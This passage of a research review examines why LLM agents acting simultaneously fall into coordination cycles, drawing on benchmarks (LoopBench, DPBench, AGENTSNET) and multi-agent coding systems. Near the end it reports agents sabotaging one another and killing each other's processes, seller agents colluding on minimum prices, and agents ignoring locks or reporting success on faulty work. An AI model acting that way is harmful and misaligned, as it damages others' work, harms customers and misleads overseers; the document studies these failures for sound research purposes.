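DeepSeek V3.2, another model from late 2025, proposed that both agents copy each other after a mismatch, the rule Opus 4.5 had warned against. If paired with the Opus program, however, the DeepSeek agent would match it by the third round, because the Opus agent stops switching after the first swap.

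Models also played this game directly, choosing a lever in each round instead of writing a program in advance. Two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 7.24 points, and two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 6.08. If both agents had always copied the other's last lever, they would have averaged 2, so these models were not simply best-responding to the last round. Both scores were close to the 6.4 that agents would average by picking levers at random until they matched. Agents could raise the average to 8.4 by each tossing a coin after every mismatch to decide whether to copy the other's last lever or keep their own.

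## Experiments that change the timing or the protocol

A direct test of the theory would have language models play an anti-coordination game on a graph and vary only whether they move simultaneously or sequentially. Two experiments each do part of this. LoopBench uses an anti-coordination game but has only simultaneous play. DPBench, the test with forks, compares both timings but uses a different game.

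### Odd rings with two colours

In LoopBench, Parsaee and colleagues placed 3, 5 or 11 copies of a model on a ring. In each of 15 rounds, all agents simultaneously chose one of two colours, trying to differ from both neighbours. They could not send messages, but each saw its own and its neighbours' past colours and kept private notes from round to round. Each setting had five runs.

With two colours on an odd ring, at least one pair of neighbours must match, and the best possible state has exactly one such pair. Each agent in that pair matches one neighbour and differs from the other, and would still match one after switching, so the state is a non-strict equilibrium. If one of the two switches, the conflict moves one place along the ring, but if both switch at once, there are three conflicts. Agents must therefore tolerate a conflict to stay at the optimum, although the prompt asked for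 a colouring in which no neighbours match.

The main score, proximity, is 100% if every round has only one conflict and 0% if the number of conflicts stays at its starting level. The table compares two OpenAI models from April 2025 with two simple rules.

| Agents | Ring of 3 | Ring of 5 | Ring of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.5% | 57.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.2% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| Revise with probability 0.3 | 75.0% | 80.0% | 83.2% |
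| Random colours | 68.8% | 54.4% | 50.0% |

On the two smaller rings, o3 scored only slightly higher than random choice, and five runs are too few to establish such a small difference. But the averages hide a large difference in behaviour. On the ring of three, either all agents match or there is exactly one conflict, so the score is the share of states in which the agents do not all match. The published percentages are consistent with 80 recorded states, counting the start and 15 rounds in each of five runs. GPT-4.1 Nano's agents all matched in 79 of these states, and o3's agents all matched in 22.

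A second score, stability, measures how rarely the number of conflicts rises. On the ring of three, the number of conflicts rose about once in 75 steps for o3, compared with eight times for the rule that revises with probability 0.3. When three agents following this rule all match, they have a 63% chance of separating each round, so they separate quickly. But they keep trying to fix the last conflict and sometimes all match again. The o3 agents took longer to separate and then mostly kept their choices.

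The stability score can be misleading on its own, because agents that all switch together never increase the number of conflicts. GPT-4.1 Nano scored 98.7% on the ring of three, the same as o3.

The notes suggest that o3's agents escaped by adding a rule to "wait one turn before switching" when in conflict. They typically began by avoiding their neighbours' colours, and added the rule after seeing the colours swing back and forth. In one run on the ring of five, three agents held their colours while the other two switched, and a round later only one conflict remained.

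Identical agents that follow the same waiting rule will all wait or move together, but these agents could come to act differently because they had different node numbers in their prompts, wrote their own notes and ran at a temperature of 1.

GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini also failed to escape the cycle. But when Parsaee and colleagues gave o3-mini the final notes from a successful o3 run, it escaped in two of three trials on the ring of three. So it may be easier for a model to carry out a waiting strategy than to discover one.

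Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, all from 2025, reached a single conflict in small trials on the ring of three. One GPT-5.1 agent proposed using node numbers to decide who moves: "smallest id switches, larger ids stay". Three agents who all follow this rule reach the optimum in one round. The trials were too few to compare the models and did not include the larger rings.

LoopBench has no sequential condition, so it cannot show how much of the failure was due to timing. Suppose 11 best responders start on the same colour and move in order round the ring, keeping their colour when indifferent. Agents 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 switch, and only agents 10 and 11 still match after one pass. In some other orders, play stops with three conflicts, because an agent that matches only one neighbour has nothing to gain by switching. GPT-4.1 Nano agents might do as well as these best responders if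 they took turns, but taking turns would not help if they switch regardless of their neighbours' colours.

### Five agents and five forks

In DPBench, Hasan and BusiReddyGari ran the fork-sharing task with simultaneous and with sequential moves, using the same default prompt and no messages. The table gives the share of episodes they scored as deadlocks, with 95% intervals in brackets. The models date from 2025.

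| Agents | Episodes per timing | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% (11–47) | 0% (0–16) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% (34–74) | 60% (39–78) |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% (48–86) | 25% (11–47) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% (59–88) | 0% (0–11) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% (74–97) | 0% (0–11) |
| Random legal actions | 30 | 13.3% (5–30) | 0% (0–11) |

Taking turns eliminated deadlock for three of the five models and reduced it for Grok 4.1, but did not help Claude Opus 4.5. Claude waited in about 36% of its actions in the sequential games that deadlocked, while Gemini waited in about 11% of its actions in sequential play.

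These are failures to share forks, so they do not test the theorem about two-step cycles. Taking turns also helps less here than in an anti-coordination game, because five agents who each pick up their left fork first will deadlock even if they act one after another. To avoid this, at least one agent has to respond to what the others already hold, for example by leaving its left fork on the table when its right one is taken.

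The comparison may also have changed more than the timing. The paper describes all five agents acting in turn within each time step in one passage, but only one agent acting per step in another. The number of meals supports the second description. Random players averaged about nine meals per 30-step episode when acting simultaneously, but only 1.4 when acting in turn. If only one agent acted per step, each had six turns in the sequential version and up to 30 in the simultaneous one. Six turns were enough for a deadlock, which needs only one grab from each agent, but they gave fewer chances for one to occur.

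GPT-5.2 had a deadlock rate of zero in sequential play, but its episodes averaged about 3.5 meals among five agents, so in most of them at least one agent did not eat. Hasan and BusiReddyGari therefore cannot have applied their rule of counting time-outs as deadlocks to these episodes.

### Messages, rules and group size

Hasan and BusiReddyGari also kept simultaneous action and changed other parts of the protocol. The table gives their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

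| Change | Episodes | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90% (74–97) | 0.15 |
| One round of messages | 30 | 86.7% (70–95) | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 20 | 0% (0–16) | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 20 | 5% (1–24) | 0.53 |
| Memory of the last five steps | 20 | 90% (70–97) | 0.27 |
| Told to predict neighbours | 20 | 5% (1–24) | 0.59 |
| Told to wait at random | 20 | 0% (0–16) | 0.28 |
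| Told which fork to take first | 20 | 0% (0–16) | 0.73 |
| Ten agents instead of five | 30 | 10% (4–26) | 1.11 |

One round of messages made no detectable difference, probably because the agents wrote their messages simultaneously and then had to act. An agent could learn that its neighbour planned the same move, but the two could not then agree on who should change. With three rounds of messages, agents could revise their plans after reading the others' plans, and 76% of the time they then did what they had announced. However, in the two-player games of Lorè and colleagues, a single message per round made play steadier.

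The agents had different names and could receive different messages from their neighbours, so they were not perfect copies and could use these differences to reach an agreement.

The rule about which fork to take first produced more than twice as many meals as random waiting, probably because agents who wait at random also waste turns waiting when they don't need to. The instruction to predict neighbours worked nearly as well at preventing deadlock, but it also included a suggestion to wait if everyone seemed likely to grab at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from prediction.

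Deadlock was much rarer with ten agents than with five, probably because it requires every agent to hold exactly one fork at the same moment. If each agent independently had a 63% chance of doing so, five agents would be deadlocked about 10% of the time and ten agents about 1%. Agents that always acted alike would deadlock at any group size, so the drop suggests that Gemini's agents did not always act alike.

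### Opinions that change together or one at a time

*When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025), a study of opinions, used asynchronous updating throughout, partly to suppress artificial oscillations, so it does not compare asynchronous with simultaneous updating.

In most runs of *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026), 32 agents answered the same two-option question, either a mathematics problem or a political statement, exchanged messages and reconsidered simultaneously for eight rounds. Each agent saw only the latest messages, much like a best responder that remembers one round. Links between agents were friendly or unfriendly, and the agents' prompt described them as tending to agree with senders on friendly links and disagree with those on unfriendly ones.

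These agents were answering questions and gained nothing by differing from one another, so they were not playing an anti-coordination game. The unfriendly links come closest to one, but they rarely made agents move away from a neighbour's answer. El and colleagues fitted a rule that measures how strongly each neighbour pulls an agent towards the neighbour's answer, for four models and both types of question. In six of the eight cases, even unfriendly neighbours pulled agents towards their answers. The only clear push away was for GPT-4o mini on political statements.

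The asynchronous run used only GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024. Each agent reconsidered at random moments, four times per run on average instead of eight, and no two did so at once. The best fitted rule correctly predicted 78–80% of later opinions on political statements and 65–66% on mathematics problems. Predicting that no agent would change its opinion was correct 77–78% and 64–65% of the time.

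El and colleagues describe the asynchronous results as similar to the simultaneous ones, but they compare how well a fitted rule predicts opinions. They do not report whether agents switched less often or settled sooner when they moved one at a time. The different number of updates would also complicate that comparison, because agents who reconsider half as often have fewer chances to switch.

The agents in the asynchronous run also acted on outdated answers from their neighbours. On its turn, an agent sent its current answer to its neighbours and then chose a new one. The neighbours didn't learn the new answer until the agent's next turn, about two rounds later on average. With this delay, the potential argument would not guarantee that even best responders settle.

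### Colouring with enough colours

Agents who take turns can colour a network without conflicts in a single pass if there is one more colour than the largest number of neighbours any agent has, because each agent can always pick a colour that none of its neighbours has taken. *AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gave agents this many colours but had them communicate simultaneously. Agents in networks of 4, 8 or 16 exchanged messages for four to six rounds, and then each agent named its final colour.

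Ten models from 2024 and 2025 were tested, and the share of runs in which they coloured the whole network correctly ranged from 5% (GPT-4.1 mini) to 62% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). They did much better at a consensus task, in which all agents had to choose the same value, with GPT-4.1 mini succeeding in 99% of runs. The tasks also differ in other ways, including the number of message rounds, but the gap is consistent with the idea that similar agents find it easier to make the same choice than different ones.

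Neighbouring GPT-4.1 mini agents chose different colours on only 58% of edges. They always had at least three colours to choose from, so random choices would have given neighbours different colours on at least 67% of edges on average. The agents' similarity and their messages therefore seem to have made neighbours choose the same colour more often than they would by chance.

A conversation between two Gemini 2.5 Pro agents shows how this can happen. One explained that it had proposed group 3 because too many agents were in group 2, and then found that several others had moved there too. The other replied that their messages had "definitely crossed". They had responded to the same crowding at the same time, as simultaneous best responders do. This single transcript does not show how common the problem was.

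In another run, an o4-mini agent tried to get agents to choose their colours in turn by asking its neighbours for priority numbers. Two agents picked the same number, and some agents later changed the colours they had announced. The plan could have turned simultaneous communication into sequential choice, but only if every agent had followed it.

Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, tested whether agents do better when they receive parts of a known algorithm, in which agents propose colours, settle conflicts with a tie-breaking rule, and then commit. They used 15 networks of 16 agents and kept the messages simultaneous. They measured error as the logarithm of one plus the square of the number of conflicting edges. The table gives the average error for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its standard error.

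| What the agents received | Error |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 1.99 ± 0.43 |
| Descriptions of the algorithm's helper functions | 0.55 ± 0.26 |
| Pseudocode for the helper functions | 0.34 ± 0.12 |
| Pseudocode for the main procedure | 1.05 ± 0.33 |
| The full pseudocode | 0.76 ± 0.25 |

An error of 1.99 corresponds to about 2.5 conflicting edges, and 0.34 to fewer than one. Pseudocode for the helper functions clearly helped, but its advantage over the full pseudocode is small compared with the uncertainty. One helper function has an agent pick at random from its remaining colours, so part of the benefit may come from symmetry breaking. Rachmut and colleagues did not test that instruction separately.

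Guidance reduced errors for Llama 3.1 8B but made little difference for Qwen 2.5 7B. Neither model coloured a whole network correctly, with or without guidance, whereas ordinary code running the same algorithm did so every time.

A language model can also write the update rule in advance and let a program carry it out, so the model does not have to decide again in every round. *RELIC* (2026) describes colouring programs written this way, which use random participation to keep similar agents from switching at the same time.

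### The missing experiment

No study found so far has compared simultaneous, sequential and random timing in one anti-coordination game while keeping the models, graph and prompts the same. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) varied when agents received information in the El Farol game, but did not compare move orders. Agents did worse when most of the information came late than when it was spread evenly.

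The square of four agents would be a good place to start, because unlike an odd ring it has states without conflicts. The table shows what different kinds of agents would do if all four started on the same action. Under random timing, each agent revises with probability ½ in each round.

| Agent's rule | Simultaneous | Sequential | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-respond to the current actions | Cycles forever | Settles | Settles |
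| Switch at every turn | Cycles forever | Keeps switching | Keeps switching |
| Choose by coin toss | Keeps changing | Keeps changing | Keeps changing |
| Never switch | Stays in conflict | Stays in conflict | Stays in conflict |

Adding sequential timing to a simultaneous design like LoopBench's makes it possible to distinguish the first two rules. Random timing then shows whether agents need a fixed order or only need to stop moving at the same time.

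A fair comparison would give agents the same number of turns under each timing and let agents moving in turn see every earlier move. The prompts should leave out the timing, because a model told that everyone moves at once might anticipate the collision, as Claude Opus 4.5 did when it wrote programs for the lever game. A separate condition could reveal the timing to measure how much this information helps.

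With four agents taking 15 turns each and 30 runs under each of the three timings, the experiment would need only 5,400 calls per model. If all 30 runs under one timing settled, the 95% interval for that timing's failure rate would extend from 0% to about 11%.

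## How deployed agent systems differ from the model

The theory of two-step cycles assumes that agents revise in common rounds, remember one round, choose between two actions, influence each other equally, have fixed payoffs and do not communicate. Agent systems in 2026 depart from all six assumptions, mostly in ways that make endless cycling less likely.

| Premise | What agent systems do | Effect on endless cycling |
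|---|---|---|
| Common rounds | Most agents work at their own pace, though some frameworks use rounds | Less likely, unless agents act long after reading |
| Memory of one round | Agents keep logs, notes and a version history | Less likely if they notice the pattern and respond differently |
| Two actions | Agents choose among many tasks and many ways of doing them | Less likely, unless they have the same favourite |
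| Symmetric influence | Planners direct workers, and many agents depend on a few shared files | Less likely if influence runs one way, more likely if it runs in a loop |
| Fixed payoffs | Finished tasks leave the list, but goals can change or conflict | Less likely as tasks run out, more likely if goals conflict |
| No communication | Agents exchange messages, reports and comments in code | Usually less likely, unless messages cross |

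The most important difference is probably that payoffs change once a task is done. Two drivers who crowd the same road face the same choice the next day. If two coding agents fix the same bug, one wastes its effort, but the bug is gone and neither has a reason to return to it. A task list therefore shrinks despite collisions, as long as some of the work from each collision is kept. Most coding agents also stop when they finish, whereas agents in the theory keep revising their choices forever. Agents that manage servers or compete for a queue fit the theory better.

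Having many actions helps less than one might expect when the agents are copies of one model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which agents running the same model started at the same time. The agents could give their branches (separate lines of work on the code) almost any name, but 18 of 30 chose "mvp-game-loop".

Agents without common rounds can still react at the same time if they all receive the same signal. *Towards self-driving codebases* (Lin) describes how the coding company Cursor ran hundreds of agents on one project. When the system required fully correct code before every commit (a saved change), a single typo could halt all the agents. Many of them then tried to fix it at once and interfered with each other. Cursor relaxed the rule, and the error rate stayed small and steady.

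### Turns, separate files and separate copies

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, describe three common designs for keeping agents from interfering with each other. The simplest runs one agent at a time. Each agent either inherits the previous one's full context or reads the current state afresh. This is sequential play, and it takes longer than parallel work would.

Another design gives each agent its own files, as Claude Code's agent teams do. This prevents a cycle only if the agents' work doesn't depend on each other's files. In the two-agent game, each agent changes only its own action, but the cycle still arises because each reads the other's action just before the other changes it.

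It is hard to give agents tasks that don't overlap. In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a manager agent divided programming work among worker agents by file. Based on the files named in each task, an estimated 21.7% of the first tasks still overlapped with another worker's files when there were up to four workers, and 35.1% did when there were up to eight.

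The remaining design gives each agent its own copy of the project and merges the copies afterwards. In the C compiler project, Anthropic had each agent claim a task by writing a text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system git forced the second to choose another. Each agent then worked on its copy and merged the others' changes before sharing its own. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) adds a manager that tracks which tasks depend on others and assigns new work to agents that finish early.

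Cursor also settled on separate copies. Planner agents create tasks, and worker agents complete them without communicating with one another. Each worker reports only to the planner that requested the task. According to Lin, this system ran for a week and peaked at about 1,000 commits per hour.

Giving each agent its own copy of the code removes most simultaneous reaction, because agents don't see each other's work until they merge. However, Git merges changes by comparing lines of text, so it can accept two changes that break the program when combined. Some systems, such as a live database, can't be copied for each agent.

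### The gap between reading and writing

When agents work in parallel on the same state, they act on stale information, so they are again reacting simultaneously. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that most of the time between reading the state and writing to it is thinking time, since a model reasons for seconds or minutes while its tools often finish in milliseconds.

Lyu and colleagues recorded an example on a live cluster run by Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many servers. Agent A had to find and repair every service running a faulty version of its software. Agent B had to create a trial copy of one of those services.

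1. Agent A listed the services that needed repair.
2. Agent B read the faulty version 4.5 seconds into the run.
3. Agent B created a trial copy with that version at 6.1 seconds.
4. Agent A repaired the services on its list at 8.2 seconds, and so missed the trial copy.

Both agents reported success, but the trial copy was still faulty. If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the repaired version. If B had gone first, A would have found the copy and repaired it too.

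The agents had changed different objects, so giving each its own objects to change would not have prevented the error. Both stopped when they finished, so they did not cycle.

Notifying agents of changes can correct such errors, but it can also keep agents reacting to each other forever. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, one agent sets x to half of y, and the other sets y to half of x. If both numbers start at 8 and the agents act at the same time, both numbers become 4, then 2, and so on, because each change makes the other agent's result outdated.

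Reacting one at a time would not stop this, because each agent would still change its number whenever the other did. Lyu and colleagues' system, CoAgent, instead ranks the agents at the start and sends notifications only from higher-ranked agents to lower-ranked ones. The higher-ranked agent sets x to 4, and the other responds by setting y to 2. The higher-ranked agent is not notified of that change, so the agents settle.

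### Conflicts in programming teams

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compared teams that chose their own tasks with teams that had preassigned tasks. Up to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2 worked on 20 programming tasks, some of which depended on others.

Agents that chose their own tasks sometimes edited the same file at once, silently overwriting each other's work. They also replaced files that teammates had written in earlier rounds and started tasks before the work those tasks depended on was ready.

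| Median result | Tasks assigned in advance | Agents chose tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36× | 0.88× |
| Extra time taken by the slowest agent | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

Teams that chose their own tasks were typically slower than a single agent. Assigning tasks in advance also had a drawback, because faster agents couldn't take over work from slower ones. Both kinds of team worked in parallel, so comparing them shows the effect of assigning tasks, not of changing the timing.

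Liu and colleagues tested a different remedy, called STORM, in which agents share one workspace. Before accepting an agent's edit, the system checks whether any file the agent has read has changed since. If so, it rejects the edit and shows the agent what is new. The table gives the average share of tests passed across 16 programming projects.

| Model | One agent | Separate copies | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
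| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4% | 63.8% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2% | 44.0% | 63.2% |

STORM did better than separate copies with all three models, but better than a single agent only with Claude. If every test counts equally, which gives large projects more weight, STORM did best with all three. With Claude, STORM cost about $290 in total, compared with about $66 for a single agent.

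The checks may not explain the whole improvement. STORM's agents could also see each other's latest code, and they left comments explaining their changes.

The evidence on separate copies is mixed. Yang and colleagues cite a result from *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* in which agents with separate copies scored 63.3%, compared with 55.5% without isolation and 57.2% for a single agent. But when Liu and colleagues told Claude agents in a shared workspace to stay out of each other's files, the agents scored 65.4%, slightly more than with separate copies.

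### Where the failure percentages come from

Yang and colleagues argue that many apparent coordination failures are problems of concurrency control, the methods that keep simultaneous users of shared data from interfering with each other. But several percentages they cite don't measure how often timing caused the failures.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports failure rates of 41% to 86.7% for multi-agent systems. These rates include failures of every kind, and the systems used models from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7.

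Yang and colleagues also attribute 36.9% of failures to "inter-agent misalignment", which they blame on outdated reads and inconsistent state. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes almost the same figure, 36.94%, from a study by Cemri and colleagues. The final version of that study gives 32.3%. The category includes agents straying from their task or acting against their own reasoning, which can happen even when only one agent acts at a time.

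In *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents answered too early, or groups didn't agree on an answer, in 135 of the 301 analysed runs (about 45%). The paper's figure of 67.1% of failures is the sum of the separate rates for early answers (37.2%) and lack of agreement (29.9%), so it counts the 67 runs with both problems twice. Both rates are also shares of all analysed runs, about half of which succeeded, rather than shares of failures.

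These problems also occurred when agents weren't using outdated data. In Silo-Bench, each agent held a fixed part of the data, and the group had to combine the parts through messages. In one run, an agent answered after contacting only 28 of 100 agents. A rule that made it wait for the others might have helped, but the data it had already received was still current.

### Duplicated work, overwritten work and oscillation

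Conflicts between agents can take three forms that are easy to confuse. Agents duplicate work when they do the same task separately. One agent overwrites another's work when its change replaces the other's. Agents oscillate when they keep reversing each other's changes, so the shared state repeatedly returns to earlier versions.

Published accounts of production systems and large projects describe agents duplicating and overwriting each other's work. The C compiler agents, for example, all fixed the same bug and overwrote each other's changes. No account found so far clearly documents oscillation caused by agents reacting simultaneously.

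Some reports describe failures that resemble a best-response cycle but may have other causes. Cursor describes work "churning for long periods of time without progress" after it introduced checks before writing, but it attributes this to agents avoiding difficult tasks and making small, safe changes. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a catalogue of 63 production incidents, including runaway loops and unlimited retries, but a single agent can get stuck in such a loop without any other agent reacting to it.

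The closest case is a test by Anthropic. It was inspired by behaviour that Anthropic saw in a real deployment but does not describe. Three copies of one model, initially unaware of each other, each had to convert the same program to a different programming language. They blocked and sabotaged each other's work, sometimes with programs that repeatedly shut down the others' processes. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

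Whichever language the program used, two of the three agents wanted to change it. The underlying cause of this conflict was their incompatible goals, not timing, so taking turns would not have resolved it, just as it doesn't in matching pennies.

Developers could look for oscillation in their version histories. Git identifies a file's contents by a hash, so a file that returns to an earlier version gets the same hash again. If a file repeatedly returns to earlier versions and different agents make the changes, that would be strong evidence of oscillation. Mieczkowski and colleagues counted how often agents replaced a teammate's file, but not how often the teammate then restored it.

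### Remedies and their costs

Each remedy for cycling removes a different premise.

| Remedy | Premise it removes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Turn order | Agents revise together | Less parallel work |
| Locks | Agents can read and change shared state at the same time | Waiting and deadlock |
| Checking before writing | Agents can act on outdated information | Repeated work |
| Random waiting | Agents always revise in the same round | Delay |
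| Fixed priorities | Influence is mutual | The same agents always give way |
| Announced intentions | Agents know only past actions | Agents may not do what they announced |

Lyu and colleagues compared several of these methods on ten pairs of tasks chosen to conflict, running each method ten times on each pair. The agents used DeepSeek V4 Flash. The results show what happens when tasks conflict, but not how often they conflict in ordinary use.

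| Method | Speed compared with turns | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5× | Only 13% of runs ended correctly |
| Locks | 1.04× | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| Check and restart | 0.93× | 0.95 restarts per run and 83% more tokens |
| Fixed order with notifications | 1.4× | Agents misjudged a notification in 5% of runs |

Locks can turn a cycle into a deadlock. If each agent in the two-agent game locks the other's action while deciding what to do, neither can change its own. The system then has to cancel one agent's attempt, which makes the two behave differently.

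At Cursor, locks reduced the output of 20 agents to that of about one to three. Lin reports that agents held locks too long or did not release them. Cursor also found that agents sometimes failed while holding a lock or ignored the locks.

Checking for outdated reads before writing works well in the two-agent game. If both agents start on A and try to switch, the one that writes first moves to B. The system rejects the other's change because the action it read is now outdated. That agent reads again, sees that the two already differ, and stays on A. On a graph with thresholds, this check ensures that every accepted change is a best response to the current actions, so the potential falls as in sequential play.

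The check has to cover everything the agent relied on, because if it covered only the agent's own action, both changes would pass and the cycle would continue. STORM checks all the files an agent has read, which can lead to many rejections. As the maximum number of workers rose from four to eight, the share of changes accepted fell from 81.2% to 67.1%.

When STORM rejects an agent's change to a file, it briefly reserves the file for that agent. Liu and colleagues added this rule to prevent two agents from repeatedly invalidating each other's work, but they don't report how often that happened without the rule.

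Random waiting requires no shared records or locks, but the delay can be long. If each round takes ten minutes, an average wait of two rounds is 20 minutes. Agents should wait before they read the state, because waiting between reading and acting would only make their information older.

Fixed priorities let agents work in parallel, but lower-ranked agents have to adapt to higher-ranked ones. When changes arrive out of order, CoAgent can often undo and reapply them in the right order. It can't undo a payment or an email, so it delays such actions until every higher-ranked agent has finished.

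Announced intentions help only if agents keep to them, and the agents in DPBench did not always do so. STORM's comments are more reliable in one respect, because they describe changes an agent has already made, but other agents can't learn from them what it is still planning to change.

Tolerating brief conflicts may be easier than preventing them. Lin says that Cursor accepts "some moments of turbulence" when agents edit the same code, and that the system soon settles. This uses some extra tokens but keeps the design simple.

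### Agents with different owners

When agents have different owners, nobody may be able to impose a turn order or ranking on all of them. Yang and colleagues point out that a change to one agent's instructions also changes the situation for the others. An agent's best response may therefore change for reasons it can't observe.

The owner of a shared resource can still control access to it. A booking system, for example, can give each time slot to the first agent that requests it and reject later requests. But drivers choosing roads or sellers choosing prices don't usually act through one system that can make them decide in sequence.

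Random waiting can help without any agreement between the agents. In the two-agent game, even if only one agent revises with probability ½ and the other revises every round, they separate in two rounds on average. In a large group, one agent waiting at random makes little difference.

Agents may also have a reason not to switch. Suppose two agents are both playing A, and that when they choose different actions, the one playing A gets the higher payoff. Each would gain by switching to B, but would gain more if the other switched instead. If both wait for the other to switch, they stay on A instead of cycling between A and B.

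Waiting can also put an agent at a disadvantage when agents compete for a limited resource. In one test, Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they sent it up to 30 requests per second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. An agent that waited longer between requests would have had fewer chances to get a job accepted, so a limit imposed by the system's owner might work better than voluntary restraint.

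Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, though it notes that success depends on the agents' instructions and motivations. Agents would also have to recognise false announcements. In an Anthropic test with four sources of information, one of which sometimes gave false information, Claude Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 62% as the false information became more frequent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

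Communication between competitors can also harm others. Anthropic placed three to eight seller agents in a pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still used a public list to match each other's prices.

Anthropic expects independently owned agents to behave less alike than copies in a laboratory, because they will have different histories and often run different models. These differences should make it easier for them to choose different options, though shared public information can still lead them to the same one.
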